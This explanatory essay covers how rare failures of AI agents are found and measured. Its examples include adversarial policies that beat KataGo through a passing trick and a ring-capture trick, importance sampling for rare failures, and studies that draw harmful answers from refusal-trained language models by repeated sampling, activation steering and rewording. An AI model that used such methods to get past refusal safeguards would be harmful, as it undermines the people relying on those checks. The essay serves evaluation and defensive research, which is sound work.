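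Strong players may be especially unlikely to find such a method by chance, since many of them learn from KataGo, and the more closely they follow its style, the more their games will resemble the ones it trained on. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses the move KataGo recommends 37.5% of the time, more often than any other professional.

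### Expecting a failure without knowing where

Some people expected KataGo to have a serious weakness. When Adam Gleave began the project that led to the attack, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. He recalls that about half thought he was extremely unlikely to find a serious weakness, while the other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident.

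This account relies on Gleave's memory of informal conversations, and he has said he wishes he had run a survey beforehand. It would be hard to claim on this evidence that the field either expected the result or was astonished by it.

The people who called the result obvious were right that a weakness existed, but as far as anyone has reported, none of them said that it involved rings. A developer who knows only that a program must fail somewhere doesn't know what to fix, but does have a reason to search for the weakness or to keep the program away from tasks where a failure would be very harmful.

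Gleave thought weaknesses were highly likely, because other machine-learning systems had them and nothing guaranteed that KataGo would play well in the worst case. He was much less sure that his team could find one that also defeated the tree search. After blocking a simpler attack, the team considered cancelling the adversary's training run and let it continue only because they had idle processors. A few days later the adversary began to win. Gleave then lowered his estimate of how much robustness improves with scale.

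KataGo's developers had a somewhat more specific suspicion. Years before the attack, *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, described training KataGo on a famously hard Go problem. It listed blind spots for unusual shapes as one of two weaknesses of modern Go programs. A large ring is an unusual shape, so the prediction was correct but broad. A 19 by 19 board allows countless unusual shapes, and KataGo handles most of them well.

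### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map, mainly through self-play. It chose its actions directly from its neural network, without tree search. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them.

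Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins against it, so at least one team won more than once. We can't tell from these totals whether the repeat winners had found a trick that kept working or were just very good at Dota.

The average team played little more than two games, so a team that noticed something odd in its first game would have had about one more to test the idea. The 99.4% win rate is therefore strong evidence of how the system did against people meeting it for the first time, but much weaker evidence of how it would have done against a team that had practised against it for a month. An earlier OpenAI program for one-against-one Dota is an example of why practice might matter. It beat professionals, but players then found that they could confuse it by luring the game's computer-controlled soldiers off their usual path, which is much simpler than outplaying it.

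### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he started with a lead of about 18 points because he had two handicap stones and KataGo received only half a point for playing White. His victory may therefore not be another case of a human finding a weakness in a superhuman program.

Shin's time limit was five hours, followed by 30 seconds a move, and KataGo had to stop computing while he was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move, which by one estimate allowed more than 100,000 visits on the match hardware, so the limit probably did not weaken it to near human strength.

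Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo had played a very unusual third move. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that the program was set to play tricky moves against a weaker opponent, so he defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre.

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points, after almost five hours of play. This was the first official win over KataGo with a two-stone handicap, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin chose the Flying Dagger, an opening that KataGo's developers had once had to teach it specially. There is no sign that KataGo misplayed it this time. Shin had memorised the correct replies, many of them from KataGo itself. A long, even sequence fills much of the board while leaving Black's lead intact. He still had to survive a mid-game fight,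 and said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose.

The third game, which Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points, had no comparable fight. It lasted 221 moves, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He gave up about seven points of his lead during the game, some of them deliberately, to keep the position simple. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI.

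Lantz asked Morse whether the ring weakness had helped Shin win, and Morse replied that it was "not at all part" of it. This is an expert's reading of the games, and it is consistent with reports that Shin won by protecting a large head start and counting carefully.

Shin's two wins out of three are still surprising. Morse says that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins roughly 90% of its online games against professionals who take two stones, when each side has a minute per move. If Shin had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough, because those games are casual and the program is different, but it suggests that something besides luck helped him. He is much stronger than a typical professional and had hours to think.

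KataGo's settings probably helped the human too. KataGo has a handicap mode, which draws on training games between copies with unequal amounts of search and makes it more likely to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer wrongly. Morse believes the organisers had turned such features down. Without them, KataGo plays more as if its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor way to make up 18 points against a human.

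Guancha gives Black's initial chance of winning as 99%, presumably a program's estimate, yet professionals with the same two-stone handicap lose to FineArt about nine times in ten. A value network that learned from games between equals can be accurate about those games and still badly misjudge a human's chances. This could be called a mild failure in an unfamiliar situation, but KataGo was not making blunders that an amateur would see, and its play did not fall nearly far enough below its usual standard to count as a failure region.

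### Who has a reason to look

A long record of use is good evidence of how a program handles situations that ordinarily come up. If it plays 3,000 typical games without a certain kind of failure that somebody would have noticed, one can be about 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than one typical game in a thousand. That may be all an amateur needs to know if she wants help reviewing her games. The estimate does not apply to games in which an opponent deliberately chooses the positions.

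The failures people notice are also a biased sample. Morse thinks KataGo has many other patterns of error, and that the ring became famous because it is so easy for humans to understand. A weakness that depended on a subtle relationship between distant groups could make KataGo lose just as many games, but observers would attribute the losses to the complexity of Go.

Most users also have no motive to search for such flaws, because they want to improve at Go, and learning to beat one version of one program won't help them much. Morse told Lantz that hunting for KataGo's mistakes was "kind of rude", and that Shin could have tried the ring attack but it would have been "lame".

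## Measuring rare failures by choosing the starting situation

Developers have an advantage over ordinary users in finding failures, because they can start an agent in any situation their simulator can produce. The usual test doesn't use this advantage. It draws starting situations at their natural frequency, runs the agent from each one and counts the failures.

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction ε of trials. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − ε)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−ε*n*) when ε is small. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs a clean run so long that an agent failing at that rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

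$$e^{-\varepsilon n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

This is where the earlier figure of 3,000 games for a one-in-a-thousand failure comes from. If the agent fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/ε trials in total. Shorter tests are easy to pass by luck. An agent with failure rate ε has a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε trials without failing, and a 14% chance of getting through 2/ε.

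In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles driven without one. By the rule above, the company would need about 300 million crash-free miles to be 95% sure that its car was worth deploying. A thousand test cars, each driving 500 miles a day, would take 600 days to cover that distance, and the company would arguably have to restart the count whenever it changed the driving policy.

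The problem also arises in simulation, where trials are easy to run. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand. Each trial began in a pose drawn from a collection of about 60 million, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 70 centimetres. After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 trials. Testing at random would take about 330,000 trials to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall, which is more than the number of episodes used for training.

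Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions saved at different points in training, and 36 never fell during the random test, so it could not rank those 36. A much longer test of 160,000 trials per version showed that reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not a safe choice. They attribute this to falls having become too rare to steer the training, which fits the earlier argument about the weighted loss.

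### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester could run far fewer trials by starting the agent only in situations where it is likely to fail. The tester could train a second network to predict failures, but this network needs examples of failures to learn from, and the finished agent provides almost none.

Uesato and colleagues took the examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. For each training episode they recorded the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise training added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent fell. They discarded the earliest episodes, when the agent fell constantly, and trained a *failure predictor* on the rest to estimate the probability that the agent will fall from a given starting pose.

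To find a failure, they drew 10,000 poses at random, which takes little computation because nothing has to be simulated. They ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent fell. This took a median of 33 trials, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. In a driving simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, it took 5 trials instead of about 1,000, a median reduction of 198 times. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

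Finding one fall doesn't tell a tester how common falls are. If the tester deliberately chooses risky starts, the agent will fail far more often than it normally would, and the result needs correcting. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each trial a weight. Let *p(x)* be the natural probability of starting in situation *x*, let *q(x)* be the probability with which the tester chooses it, and let *c* be 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Over *n* trials, the estimated failure rate is

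$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

For example, suppose 1% of poses are awkward, and the agent falls from one in a thousand awkward poses and never from any other. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 random trials would probably show no falls. A tester who draws half of the 10,000 trials from the awkward poses should see about five. Awkward poses are 50 times as common in this test as in random trials, so each fall counts as a fiftieth of a fall. Five falls therefore give an estimate of 0.1 falls per 10,000 trials, or one in 100,000.

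It might seem best to choose each start in proportion to its natural probability times its predicted risk *f(x)*. In fact, if every start carries some risk, this gives an estimate exactly as noisy as random testing. The test would hardly ever visit low-risk starts, so a rare failure in one of them would get an enormous weight. Uesato and colleagues prove that the least noisy choice uses the square root of the risk:

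$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure. To be 95% sure of getting within a factor of three of the true rate, the method needed 750 trials in the driving simulator, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

An inaccurate predictor doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the tester has some chance of choosing every situation in which the agent can fail. But in a test of realistic length, the estimate can still be much too low if the predictor gives a very low risk to a pose from which the agent falls, because the test will probably never include that pose. The researchers reduced this danger for the humanoid by using a predictor that gives higher risks to poses unlike those it was trained on.

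The method also assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in similar situations. This is plausible for balancing tasks, since a pose that topples a poor controller is probably hard for a good one too. The assumption is less safe for Go, because early KataGo networks had different weaknesses from later ones, and testers using a predictor trained on the early networks' losses might have examined the wrong positions.

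In the humanoid experiments, Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler way to find failures, restarting each agent from the poses in which it had fallen during training. This typically found a fall in about 10,000 trials, but one of the five agents no longer fell from any of those poses, though it still fell from others. Developers who judge a patch by retesting old failures could therefore miss the failures that remain.

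### The same idea in language models

These experiments date from 2018, and their agents are tiny by current standards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same central idea to measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular request. A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply.

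Ordinary repeated sampling can reveal failures that a single answer misses. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several small open models that had been trained to refuse them. When they took only the most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

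To measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues needed a version of the model that misbehaves more often. They made one rather than using an earlier version. They recorded the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and took the average difference between the two. Adding a multiple of this difference to that activity while the model writes makes it more likely to comply. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

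The comparison can only confirm probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 or more, because it uses ordinary sampling with 10,000 samples. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and those remain unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge to identify harmful answers.

Rewording a request could matter far more than repeating it. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, it was 19%. A very low failure rate in one situation can therefore be poor evidence about situations that look almost the same to a human.

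Angell and colleagues fix the input and measure the random outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead vary the input (this is Gabriel Wu, not KataGo's developer). They estimated how often, across random inputs of a given kind, a small language model would pick one particular token (a short piece of text) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

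Importance sampling did best. It adjusts the random inputs towards those that raise the score of the chosen token, so it depends on finding inputs that produce the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. This is useful because failing inputs may be practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a good cryptographic hash function to an input, but it is easy to calculate how often a given output should occur.

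Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring had hidden this problem because they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester could not make that adjustment for a real system, because the true probabilities are what the tester is trying to estimate.

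The recombination method avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu proposed an alternative that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into about 30 successive stages that each have a probability of one half, and a tester can estimate each of those from a modest sample. The new method was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. It generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while the recombination method scored better when underestimates counted much more heavily. The second scoring seems more appropriate for a safety test, since an estimate of zero for a real failure is about the worst result a test can give.

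These networks had at most four layers and were trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning. The results therefore help evaluate ways of measuring rare failures, but they provide little evidence about how often reinforcement learning agents fail. Picking a particular token is also much simpler than carrying out a harmful plan.

### Forecasting from a small sample

All the methods so far need a way to make failures more common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is far too low for the behaviour to appear during the test. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities increases with the number of queries.

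Let *Q(n)* be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the statistics of extreme values predicts that for large *n* a transformed version of *Q(n)* will lie on a straight line:

$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) = a\ln n + b$$

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest test queries and extend the line. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies −ln *Q* by two-thirds. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore a chance of about 1.7%, far higher than for any query in the test.

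Jones and colleagues tested this on 2024 versions of Claude, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. This accuracy can help a developer decide whether a risk needs attention, but an error of a factor of ten could change a close decision.

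The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts can also miss failures that form a distinct region. The line describes how risk increases among the kinds of query in the sample, so if no sampled query falls in that region, the ten riskiest carry no information about it. For example, extrapolating from a thousand ordinary games of Go would forecast only KataGo's ordinary mistakes.

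### Looking for different kinds of failure

A search that always targets the highest risk can keep finding the same failure. In the thesis that introduced MAESTRO, Samvelyan describes a method called MADRID that also searches for variety. He used it to test TiZero, a leading agent for a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and its archive stores one scenario for each combination of cell and reference policy. At each step it changes a stored scenario slightly and estimates TiZero's regret in the new scenario relative to the reference policy. If the regret is higher than in the scenario already stored for its cell and reference policy, the new scenario replaces it. A high-regret scenario near the goal therefore cannot displace a lower-regret one in midfield.

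The result is a map of where on the pitch the agent is weak, along with examples that people can study. One failure Samvelyan analyses involves the offside rule. A reference policy named TiZero-048 appears to be an earlier version of the agent. If so, the search can also reveal situations that the agent once handled better than it does now, which the humanoid results give reason to expect. Samvelyan applies the same approach to language models by searching for varied prompts that produce unwanted answers, and Meta has used it to test its Llama 3 models.

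The features chosen to organise the archive limit how varied it can be. Ball position is a natural choice for football, but it would do little to separate failures that depend on a tired-looking defence or an unusual formation. A similar search in Go might well have found KataGo's weakness if one of its features had been whether a large group formed a ring, but nobody had a reason to include that feature before the attack.

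Researchers can also test agents in situations designed separately from the training. Samvelyan tested the agents he had trained with MAESTRO on laser-tag arenas designed by people and on copies of Formula 1 circuits. In 2021 DeepMind ran a similar test on a much larger scale with XLand, a simulated world that generates three-dimensional games. DeepMind's agents earned at least some reward in every generated test game that was possible for a human.

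Counting the tasks on which an agent earns nothing is a good way to look for failure regions. An average score of 70% could mean that the agent does fairly well everywhere, or that it does perfectly on 70% of tasks and earns nothing on the rest. The XLand result is good evidence against the second possibility, at least for the kind of games its generator produces. However, earning some reward doesn't show that an agent can do a task well, since it may occasionally pick up a point by accident.

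The sample-size rule applies to tasks as well as trials. If an agent passes 1,000 randomly generated tasks, a tester can be 95% sure that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of the tasks the generator can produce. With 25 billion possible variants, as in AdA's world, the agent could still fail nearly 75 million. The rule gives no bound for tasks the generator can't produce.

### Go positions made or altered by hand

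Wang and colleagues got the idea of attacking KataGo from a single position, which one of them, Michael Dennis, built by hand so that Black could win with a simple strategy. Whenever White threatens to separate two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and eventually the connected groups surround and capture a large white one. When KataGo played both sides from this position in 2022, it lost 40% of the games as Black.

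This seemingly startling misjudgement may have a fairly ordinary cause. Black has to answer every threat, and one missed reply loses the game. If the position required 30 correct replies and KataGo found each of them 98.3% of the time, it would win only about 60% of its games. A program has unusually many chances to make the same mistake in this position, which is also nothing like those that arise in real games.

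Altering a position can test an explanation more directly. After finding that KataGo misjudged large rings of stones, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. In a pair they built by hand, the change did not affect the score, any group's liberties, which groups were alive or the best next move. Many KataGo networks from around 2022, used without search, still evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers examined only a few such pairs, but this kind of evidence best identifies a failure region because almost nothing changes except the suspected feature.

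Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, automated the search for altered positions. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where the stones would make no difference, usually inside territory that one player had already secured. A position counted only if a verifier, KataGo with 800 visits, confirmed that the extra stones barely changed the chance of winning and that the program under test then made a serious mistake. To help the verifier avoid the same mistake, the researchers made it consider the move it had chosen in the original position.

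They tested KataGo this way with different amounts of search, using positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one position where the added stones caused a failure.

| KataGo's visits per move | Badly misjudged who was winning | Chose a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
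| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

With 50 visits, the attack found a losing move in 13 of the 19 games (68%). Failures were still rare among the altered positions, since the search tried about 90,000 positions per game on average and needed only one success. They also became rarer as KataGo searched more. By one estimate, the strongest network of 2022 became superhuman at about 128 visits, well above the 50 used here.

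Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them. They could always see that the program's move was a mistake when it had used no search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched, because the remaining errors were subtler.

Many of the failures occurred because KataGo's network, which receives the most recent moves as well as the board position, relied too heavily on the last move. In a typical example, White threatens something important, the attack adds two irrelevant stones, and the network no longer treats the threat as urgent. Lan and colleagues tried averaging the network's move probabilities over two versions of the history with the moves in a different order. Without search, this reduced the success rate of attacks on the network's choice of move from 100% to 89% with two added stones, and from 84%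 to 58% with one. The improvement supports their explanation, but the remaining failures show that move order was not the whole problem.

Wang and colleagues object that the test is unrealistic. In the altered history given to the network, KataGo played a pointless stone on its previous turn, which it would hardly ever do. They add that an attacker who could control an opponent's moves could win much more easily, for example by making it resign.

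The objection is convincing if we want to know whether someone could use these positions to beat KataGo. It matters less for judging whether KataGo understands the board, since a strong human given one of these positions would not be confused by how it arose. Lan and colleagues accept that they had no systematic way to bring a program into such positions through normal play, and they suggest training an agent to do it.

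## Training an opponent to find the weakness in KataGo

To beat KataGo using only legal moves, an agent has to learn which positions KataGo misjudges and how to reach them. Wang and colleagues trained agents to do this in 2022 and 2023. The agent being trained is the *adversary*, and KataGo is the *victim*, which does not change during training.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had already trained opponents to find weaknesses in agents that controlled simulated robots (*Adversarial Policies*, 2020). Those agents were less capable than humans, and Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary in such a setting can often win by causing small changes in the other agent's movements. Go doesn't allow such small changes, because a stone goes on either one intersection or another.

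Timbers and colleagues tested their method on Go as well as poker. Their adversary won 90% of its games against a 2021 copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. The copy was private and had never played a human, so nobody knew exactly how strong it was. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with two older programs and with Lee Se-dol, and their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human. The result was good evidence that a strong self-play agent could be exploited, but it left open whether a clearly superhuman one could.

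### What the adversary may do

The adversary follows the normal rules of Go, placing a stone or passing on each turn. During training, and while choosing a move, it can also submit any position to KataGo's neural network and read the output, but it can't see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

The victim doesn't learn from its defeats. This is realistic for a program that people download and run, but in a late 2022 Reddit thread started by xutw21, Adam Gleave conceded that the lack of learning was one of the more compelling criticisms of the work, since many real systems might be updated after someone exploits them.

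A win over KataGo would be uninteresting if it came from a better Go program that had trained for longer or searched more deeply, so Wang and colleagues recorded how much computation the adversary needed in training and in play. They also looked for a cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats easily. An adversary that was simply better at Go would beat those players too.

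### How the adversary learns

The training follows KataGo's own method with four changes.

First, the adversary plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate the program it is meant to beat.

The tree search also has to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is itself. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network for KataGo's moves. From a position *s*, it continues to

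$$\text{next}(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_c\ \text{PUCT}(c) & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\[4pt] c\ \text{drawn at random from}\ P_{\text{KataGo}}(c\mid s) & \text{if KataGo is to move}\end{cases}$$

where PUCT is the formula that KataGo uses to direct its own search. The visit counts and average values in the formula leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on them.

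Suppose a move wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search models both sides as playing well, so it would concentrate on the good reply and reject the move. The adversary's search samples the good reply only one time in 50, so it gives the move about a 98% chance of winning. It can therefore find moves that are bad in general but good against KataGo.

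The prediction is exact when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it plays better than its raw network, so the adversary underestimates it. Wang and colleagues also built a more accurate version that runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. If KataGo uses 1,000 visits per move, the adversary's search then takes about 1,000 times as much computation, so they mostly used the simpler version.

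The third change is a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Running it takes about a fiftieth of the computation. The adversary starts training with random weights and no skill at Go, as KataGo did. The researchers had ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and they also thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to explore instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.

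A beginner that plays only against a superhuman opponent will lose every game, which gives it little to learn from. KataGo's training method already addressed part of this problem. It teaches the network to predict several things besides the winner, such as who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, and the network can learn about these even from games it loses.

The other part is the fourth change, a curriculum. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary can begin against a weak one and move to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold. The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. It began with a tiny early network and worked up to the strongest network of 2022, all without search. It then let that network search with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. The adversary had to win half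 its games to advance through the early stages, and three-quarters once KataGo began to search.

### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. *Pass attack*, a page of sample games, describes how the adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and then places some weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

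Under the computer scoring rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a few stray black stones can stop White from scoring a huge territory. Suppose White has 70 stones on the board and Black has 60, of which 20 are stranded in White's area. Black's corner contains 90 empty points, and the other 141 empty points touch both colours. Two humans would agree to remove the stranded stones, and White would win by 231 points to 130, before adding White's bonus for moving second. Under the computer rules, the stranded stones stay on the board and neither player gets the 141 points. Black then wins by 150 to 76.5, including the 6.5-point bonus White received in these matches.

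This adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and played on and won in the other three. After placing its last stone, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a victory by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

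Exploiting this mistake could take very little skill. Without search, one KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The 2022 network was harder to beat with simple tricks. The most successful trick, playing random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of the games in which KataGo played Black, usually because of White's bonus.

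### Was it only a scoring dispute?

Many Go players dismissed the result because KataGo was winning by any standard they recognised. One strong amateur in the Reddit thread called the research an insult to the Go community. A more careful objection was that KataGo had learned under rules that remove dead stones, but the researchers tested it under rules that don't.

The researchers rebutted this by pointing out that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, and that its self-play games had used the rules in question at least as often as any others. Those rules do remove some dead stones, but only from territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory did not meet that condition, so it would have lost these games in training as well. The researchers had also switched off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass sooner as a courtesy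 to human opponents.

Several critics changed their minds. In the forum discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter who had blamed the scoring system withdrew the claim after looking up the definition of safe territory. On Reddit, the user KellinPelrine first argued that the attack exploited the documentation more than the program, then agreed that the rules didn't fully explain the attack. Kellin Pelrine co-wrote the 2023 paper and was the team's Go expert.

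With a few more search visits, KataGo calculates that it loses if both players pass, so it plays on. Passing was therefore a mistake under the rules it was playing by. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that such positions might be so rare in self-play that the network had little opportunity to learn about them.

However, this also makes the weakness much less important, because hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, meaning 64 visits. David Wu, KataGo's developer, objected that 64 visits might be barely enough in familiar positions, so there was no reason to expect them to be enough in very unfamiliar ones. He also tried the published positions and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing.

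The original figure made the attack look much stronger than it was. When the researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, an adversary with an exact model of KataGo's search won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits but only 8% when it used 16, and it could not win against 32 or more.

### A fix and its side effect

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that stops it from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch did little harm to KataGo's general strength. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, and with 2,048 visits it won 461.

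The passing trick comes close to meeting the working tests for an isolated bug, because a little search defeats it and one local change removed it. But the change introduced a different weakness. Go has a kind of standoff, called *seki*, in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever moves there first loses their stones. The right decision is often to pass. The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass, so it sometimes had to fill one of its own liberties. In one example, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

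The patch also made KataGo tedious to play against, because it kept playing long after the game was decided. The patch was mainly useful for research, because it removed the easy win and the adversary had to find another way to win.

### The ring attack

In the Reddit thread, Gleave had told the critics that enough search might well make KataGo safe, and guessed that it would take about 1,600 visits. KataGo needed fewer than that to withstand the passing trick, but 1,600 was far too few against the next attack.

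The second adversary, trained against the patched program, wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large ring of KataGo's stones. By January 2023 it was winning more than 77% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and further training made it much stronger. The table gives the final results against the strongest network of 2022, without the patch. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
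|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program with 4,096 visits, so its success did not depend on any odd behaviour the patch might have caused.

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each and could easily be off by ten percentage points. In those games, KataGo also spread its search over many parallel threads (1,024 in the last row), which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on fewer threads. Even so, ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, according to Wang and colleagues. Wu wrote in the Reddit thread that programs in serious competitions typically use between several million and tens of millions of visits, so the attack worked at roughly tournament settings.

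Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. Each game took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so much by the end of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

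The adversary's results on smaller boards also suggest that it wins because of the ring. It trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards. It formed rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12 and won only on those sizes, whereas the passing trick worked on every size.

### One game from start to finish

*Game analysis* gives Pelrine's commentary on a game in which a slightly earlier version of the adversary, playing White, beat the patched KataGo. KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and the adversary used 600.

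White played poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White mostly placed its stones close to the edge, which let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later, because a program that is already very strong in an area can safely ignore moves there.

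At move 74, White started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the upper left, while KataGo's group grew around the white stones until it formed a ring with white stones both inside and outside it.

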